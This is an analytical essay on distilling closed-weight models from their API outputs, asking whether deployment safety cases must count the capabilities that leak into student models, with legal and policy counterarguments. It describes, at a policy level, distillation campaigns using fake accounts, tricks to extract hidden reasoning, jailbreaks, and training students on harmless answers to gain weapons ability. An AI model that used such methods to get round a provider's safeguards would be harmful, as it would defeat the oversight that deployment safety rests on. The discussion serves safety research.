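# Distillation of model outputs and the safety of closed-weight AI deployments

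## How a model's answers can train another model, and why safety arguments rest on deployment

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to turn large, slow models into small, cheap ones. It also works when the student's developer can only buy the teacher's answers, which has made it a safety policy issue. Many of the most capable AI models are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters (the weights) private and lets customers send requests through an API, an interface that returns the model's outputs but not the model itself. The developer can then filter requests, watch for misuse and choose its customers, and it bases its argument that the model is safe to offer on those controls. The controls don't apply to a new model that a customer trains on the outputs.

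### Learning from another model's outputs

A very large network, or an average over many networks, predicts better than a small one but takes too much computation to run for many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean addressed this problem in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had shown that a single small model can take over what a large collection of models has learned. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the same idea, attributes the term "knowledge distillation" to Hinton and colleagues.

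Their insight was that a trained classifier supplies more than a label. Given a photograph of a BMW, it puts nearly all its probability on the right answer, but it still rates a garbage truck as many times likelier than a carrot. Those ratios among the wrong answers carry information about how the model generalises, and the bare label "BMW" contains none of it. To make the ratios large enough to learn from, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities q:

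q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the raw scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1 the probabilities come to about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, and the last two hardly affect training. At a temperature of 5 they come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student learns to reproduce these softened probabilities, or soft targets, by minimising

L = −Σ_k q(k | x) log p(k | x)

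where x is the input, q(k | x) the teacher's probability for label k, and p(k | x) the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 test errors on a standard set of handwritten digits, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit, it made 74. The comparison is a little generous to distillation, since the large network had protection against overfitting and the small one had none. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, largely because one parameter set its baseline score for that digit far too low. After they raised that parameter, it recognised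 98.6 per cent of them. The student could learn about a digit it never saw because the teacher's probabilities showed which 2s looked more like a 3. However, the researchers used the test set to choose the size of the correction, and the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a language model rarely get.

Hinton and colleagues also argued that a model's knowledge can be seen as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, though people tend to identify it with the model's parameter values. A network with a different architecture can learn this mapping too. On this view, a developer who keeps the weights private but sells the model's answers is selling samples of the mapping.

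A language model is a classifier as well: at each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what distillation becomes for such models, with machine translation as their test. The direct extension applies the loss above at every word, and so needs the teacher's whole list of probabilities each time. Kim and Rush also tried to match the teacher over complete sentences. A sum over all possible sentences is out of reach, so they replaced the teacher's distribution with one sentence ŷ, the best translation of the source s that an approximate search of the teacher's outputs could find. That leaves

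L = −log p(ŷ | s) = −Σ_j log p(ŷ_j | s, ŷ_1 … ŷ_(j−1))

The method is to train a teacher model, have it translate the training set, and then train a student model on those translations as if people had written them. At each position, training penalizes the student for giving low probability to the word the teacher wrote. This step needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

This substitute worked even though the single sentence accounted for only about 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability on German-to-English. Training on the teacher's sentences beat word-by-word matching on English-to-German and did about as well on Thai-to-English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Kim and Rush note that one could also draw sentences at random from the teacher, because the full loss is the average of −log p over such draws. An ordinary API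 answer is a similar kind of draw, unless the provider has altered it.

To see it in a present-day model, suppose a customer asks what a shirt cost before a 20 per cent discount brought it down to £40, and the teacher returns:

*£40 is 80% of the old price.*
*The old price was 40 ÷ 0.8 = £50.*

The customer stores the question as the input and these two lines as the target. If the student gives the token "0.8" a probability of 0.1 where the teacher wrote it, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. Training raises the probability, and at 0.9 the token adds only about 0.1. Distilling a language model usually means repeating this over many thousands of questions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes it as supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers, where the teacher writes the answers.

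A teacher model can grade a student model's answers as well as supply examples. Developers train models to solve hard problems largely through reinforcement learning. As *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model generates many responses to difficult questions, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The responses therefore have to be scored. A short program can check a sum, but an essay or a business analysis needs a judge, which can be a stronger model. The student then learns from its own attempts and gets only grades from the teacher.

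Reinforcement learning also needs a steady supply of varied problems that are hard enough to be worth attempting. Libon and colleagues point out that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale, so a teacher that writes new tasks saves a student's developer work even if it never solves one of them. All three uses appear in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic described them collecting high-quality responses, using Claude to score against rubrics, and generating tens of thousands of tasks.

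Developers often combine these methods. Javaheri and colleagues cite many training pipelines that alternate distillation with reinforcement learning, including one that repeated the cycle three times, using the improved model to write better data for each new round. In that case the teacher was the developer's own model. Anthropic states in the same post that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Unauthorised distillation applies the same procedure to a model whose provider's terms of service forbid it. Accusers call this a "distillation attack", although each request may look like any other customer's.

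### What an API gives a student

How much a student model can learn depends on what the API returns. The API always returns the final text, which is all that Kim and Rush's loss requires.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes an answer. Libon and colleagues consider it an especially rich source for a student, which learns from it how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. In the shirt example, a student that saw only "£50" would learn little it could use on the next question, whereas the division by 0.8 applies to every problem of the same type. The main providers now withhold the trace. According to Javaheri and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary instead, which gives a student the outline of a solution but omits many of the steps. Libon and colleagues note that providers also summarise to shorten the wait for an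 answer.

Token probabilities can serve as soft targets like those used in 2015. If an API returned the probability of every token in the vocabulary, a student could learn not only which token the teacher chose at each position but also how likely the alternatives were. An API may instead return probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, which are less useful than the full set but more useful than text alone. Libon and colleagues report that token probabilities were widely available early on and that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

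Tool calls are the instructions a model issues to other software, for instance to search the web, edit a file or run a program. A sequence of them shows step by step how the model carried out a long task, including which tools it chose, what settings it used and what it did after a failure. The final message to the user may include none of this. The calls may therefore be more useful than the message to anyone who wants to build an agent, a system that carries out such tasks by itself.

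Some APIs also let customers set the sampling temperature or write the opening words of the model's reply (response prefill). DeepSeek supports prefill, but Anthropic has removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Libon and colleagues treat each of these features as a separate choice by the provider that varies between companies and model generations. A finding about what students learn through one API may therefore not hold for another, or for the same company's API a year later.

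### What a safety case claims

A developer that offers a powerful model has to explain why doing so is acceptable, and a growing number of researchers want developers to do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to ensure safety. Critics object that a safety case can give false comfort because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

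A safety case has an objective, arguments that the developer has met it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. The scope includes API access to the model for anyone with a free account, and an automated monitor that reports suspected violations to staff. They write that the key elements of the setting for AI are who can access the model and how.

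Some claims in a safety case depend heavily on how the model is deployed, and others hardly at all. A weights-level claim is about the model itself and should hold however anyone deploys it. A deployment-specific claim depends on the provider's filters, monitoring and choice of users. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI safety cases, draws a similar line between inability arguments, that a system could not cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", and control arguments, that it could not do so "given control measures".

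Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with them in September 2026, contains an example of each. The two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted individuals and organisations. On the development of new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that the model cannot replace the specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only experts would catch. This is a weights-level claim, so if it is true, it applies to both products and would still hold if someone stole the weights.

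Anthropic treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons that already exist. It argues that the catastrophic risk is low, though not negligible, because real-time classifiers screen the traffic, access controls govern exemptions, a bounty programme pays for reports of flaws, staff can respond quickly to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and security measures protect the weights. The argument depends on these measures, so it covers only deployments that have them.

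A weights-level claim also has limits. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain of its judgement about new weapons, and restricts the model's help with dual-use biology anyway. Other people may also add to what a model can do, so the illustration by Buhl and colleagues leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the computation used in pre-training, after which the developer must write a new case. Some weights-level claims concern a model's behaviour rather than what it is unable to do. When Anthropic released the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would score similarly because both are the same underlying model.

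### Why very capable models need claims about deployment

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a current system that rested on inability alone. It argued that the model could not cause catastrophic harm because it lacked certain dangerous abilities. They expected that more capable systems would need arguments about safeguards, and by 2025 such systems were close. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic's decision to activate a stricter tier of safeguards for its latest release. The paper's example assumes an assistant that gives meaningful help towards serious harm when its safeguards are off, so the developer cannot argue inability and has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety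 and Security* (2025) also argues that a model with dangerous capabilities needs explicit measures against misuse. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a safety-case framework for models that might manipulate people, extends the point to later systems, which will probably be too capable for inability arguments.

Only a developer that keeps its weights private can rest a safety argument on how the model is deployed. Restricted access and controlled deployment stop working once anyone can download a model, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and nobody can reverse the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily, for instance by further training, while providers of closed models keep greater control and monitoring. A developer whose model has a dangerous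 ability can therefore withhold it, release the weights and accept the consequences, or sell access and argue that this particular deployment is safe. Selling access earns money, and the developer can still reverse the decision later.

In the worked example of such a defence by Clymer and colleagues, a developer estimates the risk of a given kind of harm without the assistant, then the risk with it deployed. The difference, the marginal risk, must stay below a threshold. To measure the safeguards' contribution, a red team (people whose job is to defeat them) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then uses a cost model to estimate from the delay how many attackers would give up. The evaluation continues after release, and the developer commits to tightening safeguards or restricting access before the estimated marginal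 risk crosses the threshold.

The conclusion depends on three claims. The first is that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices, defined in the paper as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, along a pathway its developer has studied. The second is that safeguards and procedures keep that pathway's risk below the threshold. The third is that the safeguards stay in place and effective throughout the deployment. These claims don't fit a student model well, because its builder may be a well-funded company and it runs on that company's machines, where the assistant's developer can't screen requests with a classifier or ban accounts.

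Capability leakage is the gain in another model's abilities from training on a deployed model's outputs. The questions are whether a safety argument that relies on controlled deployment must account for this leakage, and what it would take to limit it.

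## The case that a safety argument must count what leaves through outputs

The case for counting capability leakage starts from a gap in the usual argument for selling access to a dangerous model. Set out in steps, a typical deployment-specific argument looks like this:

1. Without safeguards, the model could give someone serious help with a catastrophic task, such as making a chemical weapon.
2. The safeguards stop users from getting that help.
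3. Nobody can steal the weights.
4. Therefore the deployment is acceptably safe.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a company buys a few million answers about ordinary chemistry, programming and planning, which the safeguards have no reason to block, and trains its own model on them. If that model can then help with the weapon, the safeguards have worked as designed, the weights are still on the developer's servers, and the help is available anyway. The argument also needs the premise that the outputs the safeguards let through do not allow anyone to build another system that gives the help.

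A developer that counts weight theft as a risk but ignores distillation should explain why it treats them differently. Theft matters because the thief can run the model without filters, monitoring or account bans. A student model with the same ability and no safeguards is dangerous for the same reason.

One explanation is that a thief gets all of the model's ability and a distiller only some of it. However, a student doesn't have to match its teacher to be dangerous. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a closed model's harmless chemistry answers and found that they improved at chemical-weapons tasks. The researchers concede that such students don't yet match frontier models, but they warn that a teacher far above a danger threshold could still lift a student over it. Suppose the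 student scores w before distillation and the teacher scores s, and call the share of that gap the student closes g (the performance gap recovered). The student reaches a danger threshold θ when

w + g(s − w) ≥ θ, or g ≥ (θ − w) / (s − w)

If the student's initial score w is 20 and the danger threshold θ is 60, a teacher that scores 70 is dangerous to distil only if the student closes 80 per cent of the gap between them. With a teacher that scores 120, closing 40 per cent is enough. Stronger teachers therefore make it easier for the student to reach the threshold, unless students close a smaller share of a wider gap.

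### Where the premise is missing in a worked example

None of the claims in the safety case outlined by Clymer and colleagues concerns training on outputs. They claim that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices along one pathway, which, read strictly, would also rule out dangerous student models. But they support this claim with expert assessment of tests on the assistant itself, and those tests can't show what a different model might learn from its answers. Their claim that the safeguards will last rests partly on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them, but a distiller can leave them in place.

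The omission also affects the arithmetic. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts expected in a year, D the damage if one succeeds, p(t) the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying. Safeguards lower p(t) by costing the attacker time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

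p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can use ten a day takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker has the same chance of success only after 100 days, and many attackers will have given up by then. For anyone who can use a student model that doesn't refuse, E(r) is zero. The only protection left is that the student's answers may be worse than the assistant's.

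The developer's promise to tighten safeguards or restrict access has the same weakness. In this example, the developer must act within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard and found that the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a month was quick enough. Cutting off access works against a jailbreak because the attacker still needs the assistant. It also stops a distiller from collecting more answers, but it has no effect on a student model that has already finished training.

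### Whether a weights-level claim escapes the problem

A developer could try to avoid this by arguing that the model can't give the help, so its answers can't pass that ability on. This is a much better defence against leakage than a filter, provided the claim is about the weights themselves.

The label on a safety case does not always show whether the case depends on the developer's oversight. Google DeepMind published what it called an inability case about scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers don't want. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether RobotCorp, a company building on the model, could reuse that case. It finds that the case covered only deployment inside Google and assumed Google's oversight. The paper therefore argues that it was really a control case, because a customer "acquires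 the AI, not the oversight environment". Someone who builds a student model is in a similar position, since they get less of the AI than a customer does and none of the oversight.

*Safety Cases* sets a harder test for a genuine inability claim. Developers must show that the model would fail at the relevant tasks even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, and after fine-tuning on examples of those tasks. Such a claim already covers much of what a distiller could do.

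It may still leave some students out, because they can learn from more than one source. Let A stand for a system's ability at the dangerous task. The developer has shown that A(teacher) is below the threshold θ. The builder of the student has other resources, such as a base model, private data and other companies' APIs, which alone would produce a model with ability A(own). The teacher's limits carry over to the student if

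A(own + teacher's outputs) ≤ max{A(teacher), A(own)}

The student's capability is at most that of the teacher or that of the best model its builder could have made without the teacher's outputs, whichever is greater. If this holds and both are below θ, the student is too.

The condition is most plausible when the student starts out weaker than the teacher in every relevant respect and trains only on the teacher's answers, because it is then trained only to imitate the teacher. The builder can improve on this somewhat by asking each question many times and keeping the best answers, but needs some way to recognise them.

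The condition can fail when the student combines skills from different sources. Suppose a task has two stages that must both succeed. One teacher completes the first stage 90 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent of the time, while another teacher has the opposite strengths. If the stages are independent, each teacher completes the whole task about 4.5 per cent of the time, and both developers can truthfully report that their model is nearly useless for it. A student that learned each stage from the better teacher would succeed about 81 per cent of the time.

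Thorough testing should catch some of these cases. If the first developer had fine-tuned its own model on good examples of the second stage, it would have seen the success rate jump and dropped the inability claim. So the claim accounts for leakage only as far as the developer's tests included the kind of data and further training that a student's builder could use. *Safety Cases* requires the people running such tests to be "sufficiently competitive" with those who would misuse the system. This standard is reasonable when the misuser is an individual, but a rival laboratory may have a stronger base model and far more computing power than the testers.

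Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, because the student is rewarded for correct answers whether or not the teacher could have produced them. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on degraded outputs largely caught up with students trained on the full reasoning traces. No student was shown to overtake its teacher, but the result does show that the quality of the outputs need not determine the student's final level. A teacher can also serve as a judge, as Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude, and judging is often easier than doing. A model that couldn't plan a difficult synthesis might still notice that a proposed plan leaves out a step. The student's progress then depends on how accurately the teacher judges, which the developer's evidence that the model can't do the task itself doesn't measure.

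It doesn't follow that weights-level claims are worthless against distillation. For the claim to be true and the leakage still dangerous, the builder has to fall short of the threshold alone and pass it with the teacher's help:

A(own) < θ ≤ A(own + teacher's outputs)

If the teacher is below θ, this mostly applies to builders who are already close to it. They are probably few and well funded, and many might have crossed θ later on their own, so a true inability claim greatly shrinks the problem. A deployment-specific claim does not shrink it in this way, because it assumes the teacher is above θ, and plain imitation could then be enough for a student to cross the threshold.

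### Risk across many models

Before the current dispute over distillation, several researchers had argued that developers can't establish safety by examining one model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email whose link leads somewhere harmful. The model that writes it never sees the website, so it could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, and that people should judge a release by its marginal risk. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, objects to ruling out safety measures at any level, since some work best in the model and others in the system around it.

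The essay by Narayanan and Kapoor gives one reason to count leakage. They see one notable safety advantage in closed models, which is that the provider can review a customer's past requests, identify misuse and suspend the account, and the prospect of being caught may deter people. The provider loses that advantage when a student model runs on someone else's computers. But their emphasis on marginal risk could also help a developer who wants to leave leakage out, if good open-weight models already offer most of what a student would learn.

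Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extend the point from one model's context to the other models available. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. A strong model with good safeguards will do the difficult part, and a weak model with no safeguards can do the rest. Each model may be safe when its developer tests it alone, since the strong one refuses the harmful request and the weak one isn't capable enough, yet together they can complete the task. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could add substantial risk, and that developers should reassess a deployed model whenever someone releases another that could be combined with it.

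They add that combining models does not help a person who could do the whole job unaided, so the argument matters only for people with limited abilities or for tasks that need automation. The same is true of distillation. They also mention that someone might in future fine-tune an open model specifically to exploit a stronger one. A pair of models works only while the strong one remains available, whereas Kaunismaa and colleagues stress that their fine-tuned models no longer need the closed model once training ends, so banning the account afterwards does not remove the capability.

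David Glukhov and several collaborators reached a related conclusion by studying output filters. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that a filter can't guarantee safety by judging whether each output is acceptable, because a user can assemble acceptable pieces into an unacceptable whole. In a follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the attacker learns instead. For a dangerous question, let p be the attacker's confidence in the right answer before using the model and p′ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

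p′ · log(p′ / p)

With natural logarithms, an attacker whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2.0 on this measure. An attacker who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 has the same ninefold increase but scores only about 0.02, because they still have almost no idea of the answer. The measure captures marginal risk because it compares attackers with their own starting point, and a student model can be compared before and after training in the same way. Glukhov and colleagues studied attackers who reason over the answers they collect rather than train on them, so applying the measure to distillation extends their work.

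Conventional safety practice doesn't clearly cover this kind of risk. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" assessment of a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will meet, from "upstream" assessment of a model's general properties, such as whether it can evade human control. A student model trained on another model's outputs will operate outside the original system's context of use, and its abilities aren't a property of the original model either. A developer could therefore do both kinds of assessment well without ever considering the student model.

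Anthropic treats unauthorised distillation as a safety matter as well as a commercial one because the resulting models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies put on their own. It also warns that the danger multiplies if the distiller releases the weights. Anthropic offered no measurements for this in its February 2026 post, and it has an interest in the claim, since it sells the model and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Its reasoning is still sound for most safeguards. Of the six that Clymer and colleagues list, only refusal training and part of the daily patching of jailbreaks change the model itself. The others, such as classifiers and account bans, operate on the provider's side of the API, so training on the model's answers can't reproduce them. Refusals could carry over if the distilled model's builder kept them in the training data,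 but someone collecting useful answers has good reason to discard them. The builder could install new safeguards, and a company that sells its model to the public may well do so. But the original developer can't guarantee this, and users can remove the safeguards if the builder releases the weights.

### The objection that no deployment would pass

Critics can reply that this standard would rule out every deployment. Users can learn something from any useful answer, and Jones and colleagues themselves note that a model good only at explaining things, for example by summarising server logs, could help a weaker model cause harm. A developer that had to show that nothing useful leaves through the outputs could never sell access.

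This objection has some mathematical support. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that returns the real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep the expected leakage per request within a limit ε, the provider has to set t to ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If the worst answer leaks 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, customers get a real answer one time in ten, and the service is a tenth as useful to them. They also prove, more generally, that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage restricts what honest users can learn when their questions resemble the dangerous ones.

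The guarantee also weakens as requests accumulate. In the simplest case, where no dependence between the answers helps the attacker, k requests can leak up to k times ε. On a question with four possible answers, an attacker who starts by guessing can gain at most log 4, or about 1.39. With a limit of 0.001 per request, the guarantee therefore rules out nothing after roughly 1,400 requests, and distillation usually takes many more than that. These are worst-case figures, and real leakage may be far lower. Still, they suggest that a developer will not be able to prove that its outputs leak nothing and still have a product worth buying.

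The missing premise doesn't require that proof. Clymer and colleagues already tolerate marginal risk below a threshold, and leakage can enter the same sum:

risk through users + risk through theft + risk through student models − risk without the deployment ≤ threshold

A developer could satisfy this premise despite a good deal of leakage, as long as the leakage didn't give anyone catastrophic ability. The developer can also limit the premise to a particular kind of distiller. Libon and colleagues describe a distiller by how many requests it can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. A premise about someone who can make 10,000 requests is much easier to support than one about "anyone". The premise matters only for models that have the dangerous ability or come close to it, so it doesn't affect most commercial deployments.

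Subtracting the risk that would exist anyway also protects developers from blame for risk they didn't create. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a student trained on the closed model adds little risk. The developer should then admit that its safeguards prevent little risk too, because anyone the closed model refuses can use the open one.

This subtraction can hide a shared problem, however. Suppose five companies sell answers of similar quality. Each can say that its own contribution is close to zero because a distiller would have learned the same things from the other four. All five may be right, but the student model exists only because companies sell such answers, and the risk would not appear in any single company's safety case. Researchers who study all available models therefore have reason to want an estimate of the combined leakage as well as each provider's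 share, and no provider can produce the combined estimate alone.

Some deployments would still fail. If a model were so far above the threshold that training on a modest number of purchased, harmless answers could bring a mediocre student model past it, the developer would have to restrict what it sells or to whom. Developers already accept a similar conclusion about weights when they decline to release a model they consider too dangerous. Jones and colleagues would also count the benefits, since good explanations help programmers fix the flaws that attackers exploit, and a developer might reasonably accept some leakage for that.

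## The case that leakage belongs outside a deployment's safety argument

Many people who build or study AI models think providers exaggerate the problem of distillation. Most of them have written about trade policy, contracts or competition, but a developer could take from them most of the argument for leaving capability leakage out of a safety case. The developer could argue that it is responsible for its own system and customers, and that whoever trains a student model is responsible for the student. It could add that strong rivals get most of their ability from their own work, that distillation is a normal technique that the law often permits, and that the companies raising the alarm have money at stake.

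### Who answers for the student model

A safety case covers a particular system in a particular setting because its developer has to test the claims in it. Anthropic can attack Claude's filters and read its own logs, but it can't test a model that another company has yet to train from a base model and private data that Anthropic has never seen. If a safety case had to cover every such model, its developer could never finish it.

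It is also hard to say where the developer's responsibility would stop. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives an example in *The distillation panic*, a May 2026 essay in Interconnects. A team uses a GPT model to write the first training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The tool then processes many documents, and the team trains a new model on the result, often from scratch. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT.

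Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, may have learned from Claude indirectly. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, reports that its post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, began with supervised fine-tuning on data from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Anthropic accuses Kimi's maker, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, of training on Claude's answers. If Anthropic is right and those answers went into Kimi K2.5, they also influenced Inkling, which Anthropic could hardly have assessed in a safety case for Claude.

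Thinking Machines tested Inkling for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and also commissioned outside testers. It reports that Inkling refused more reliably than Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a benchmark of weapons and violence requests that a model should refuse. Inkling scored 78.0 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1 per cent. Responsibility can pass to customers in the same way, as The Next Web (2026) notes that those who fine-tune Inkling own the resulting model and carry its safety risk.

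This is a sensible way to assign blame, but a safety case also has to estimate what will happen if the developer deploys the model. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a person who uses the assistant to make a weapon is a criminal and deserves most of the blame. The developer still counts the expected damage, because what matters is how much harm the deployment adds. A company that trains a dangerous student and skips the safety work is at fault too, but that doesn't reduce the harm. The teacher's developer also can't assume that every student's builder will be as careful as Thinking Machines. On the same FORTRESS test, the open-weight models that Thinking Machines compared ranged from 36.0 to 78.0 per cent.

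Other industries expect manufacturers to consider what third parties will do. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including uses that the instructions forbid. A provider that has already caught companies distilling its model would have difficulty arguing that further attempts were unforeseeable.

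Chemical regulation is a better precedent for leaving leakage out. Under European rules on major accidents, the operator of a site that stores large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser has to write a safety report on fires and explosions there. The report does not have to cover the risk that a buyer makes a bomb from the fertiliser. A separate European law on explosives precursors addresses that risk by restricting sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate to the public and requiring sellers to report suspicious purchases. The operator can leave the risk out of its report because somebody else is responsible for it. For distillation, providers have mostly relied on their own terms of service to control the risk outside the deployment.

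### Ordinary practice and the law

Lambert's main complaint in Interconnects is that the phrase "distillation attack" makes an ordinary technique sound criminal. He says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that Ai2's own Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widespread in the post-training of the year's frontier models, though this includes companies distilling their own models.

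Lambert objects to some of what the Chinese laboratories allegedly did, such as tricking a model into revealing reasoning its provider meant to hide, which he would call jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that legislators will target distillation in general and make it legally risky for Americans to use Chinese open-weight models. Academics and small companies depend on those models, and he estimates that replacements would take more than six months to build and win users.

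Most closed-model providers' terms ban training competing models on model outputs. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce this ban. A provider probably has no copyright in its model's answers, and several providers give customers whatever rights exist. That leaves a claim for breach of contract, which faces preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims.

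The closest precedent is a suit by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states held that copyright law preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation. Many other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so copyright law does not preempt a claim for breaching it. The outcome of a distillation claim may therefore depend on which court hears it.

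Competition law also casts doubt on contract terms that bar customers from competing. A company can usually refuse to sell to a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it sells to everyone on condition that they don't compete. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, cautions that a distiller would still have to prove harm to competition, which is difficult when several laboratories sell similar models. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to uphold bans on harmful uses than bans on competition, because bans on harmful uses protect the public rather than control who may copy.

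Variant distinguishes between how a distiller gets the answers and what it does with them. Companies that open fake accounts after a ban could face several legal claims, including one under the federal anti-hacking statute. A company that trains on answers it obtained honestly has a decent argument that it broke no enforceable rule. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a provider has little recourse against a distiller who buys chat logs from a legitimate customer. Providers have also considered trade secret claims, but the think tank LawAI considers these very unlikely to succeed at present. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* gives the providers' best argument, which is that taking apart a product you bought is different from extracting something the owner chose not to release.

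These arguments show that much distillation is legitimate, but they weaken the argument about scope. The fertiliser operator's safety case can stop at the site boundary because an enforceable law covers the buyers. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the equivalent rule for distillers is weak even within the United States. Variant adds that the laboratories most willing to use fake accounts tend to be in countries that won't enforce an American judgment. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to restrict, and such a law could one day justify a narrower safety case. For now, a provider can't rely on its terms as a safeguard.

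Whether distillation is lawful also has little to do with how dangerous it is. A student model trained on honestly purchased answers can do the same things as one trained on the same answers obtained through fake accounts. Lambert's distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but a safety case has to include both students.

The worry about research and competition has more force, because a provider that counted leakage might cut off everyone who trains on its outputs. It could instead sell training rights to verified companies, with metering and audits, and withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities, as the venture capital firm Sequoia proposes for frontier laboratories in its essay *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The provider could estimate leakage from that arrangement far more easily than leakage through resellers it can't identify.

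### How much rivals owe to their own work

Another defence is that leakage is real but contributes too little to belong in the safety case. Lambert made this argument in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), published as the news of Anthropic's accusations broke. He judged that DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude was too small to matter much to its next model. He thought the larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax could have meaningfully improved their models, but he did not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve.

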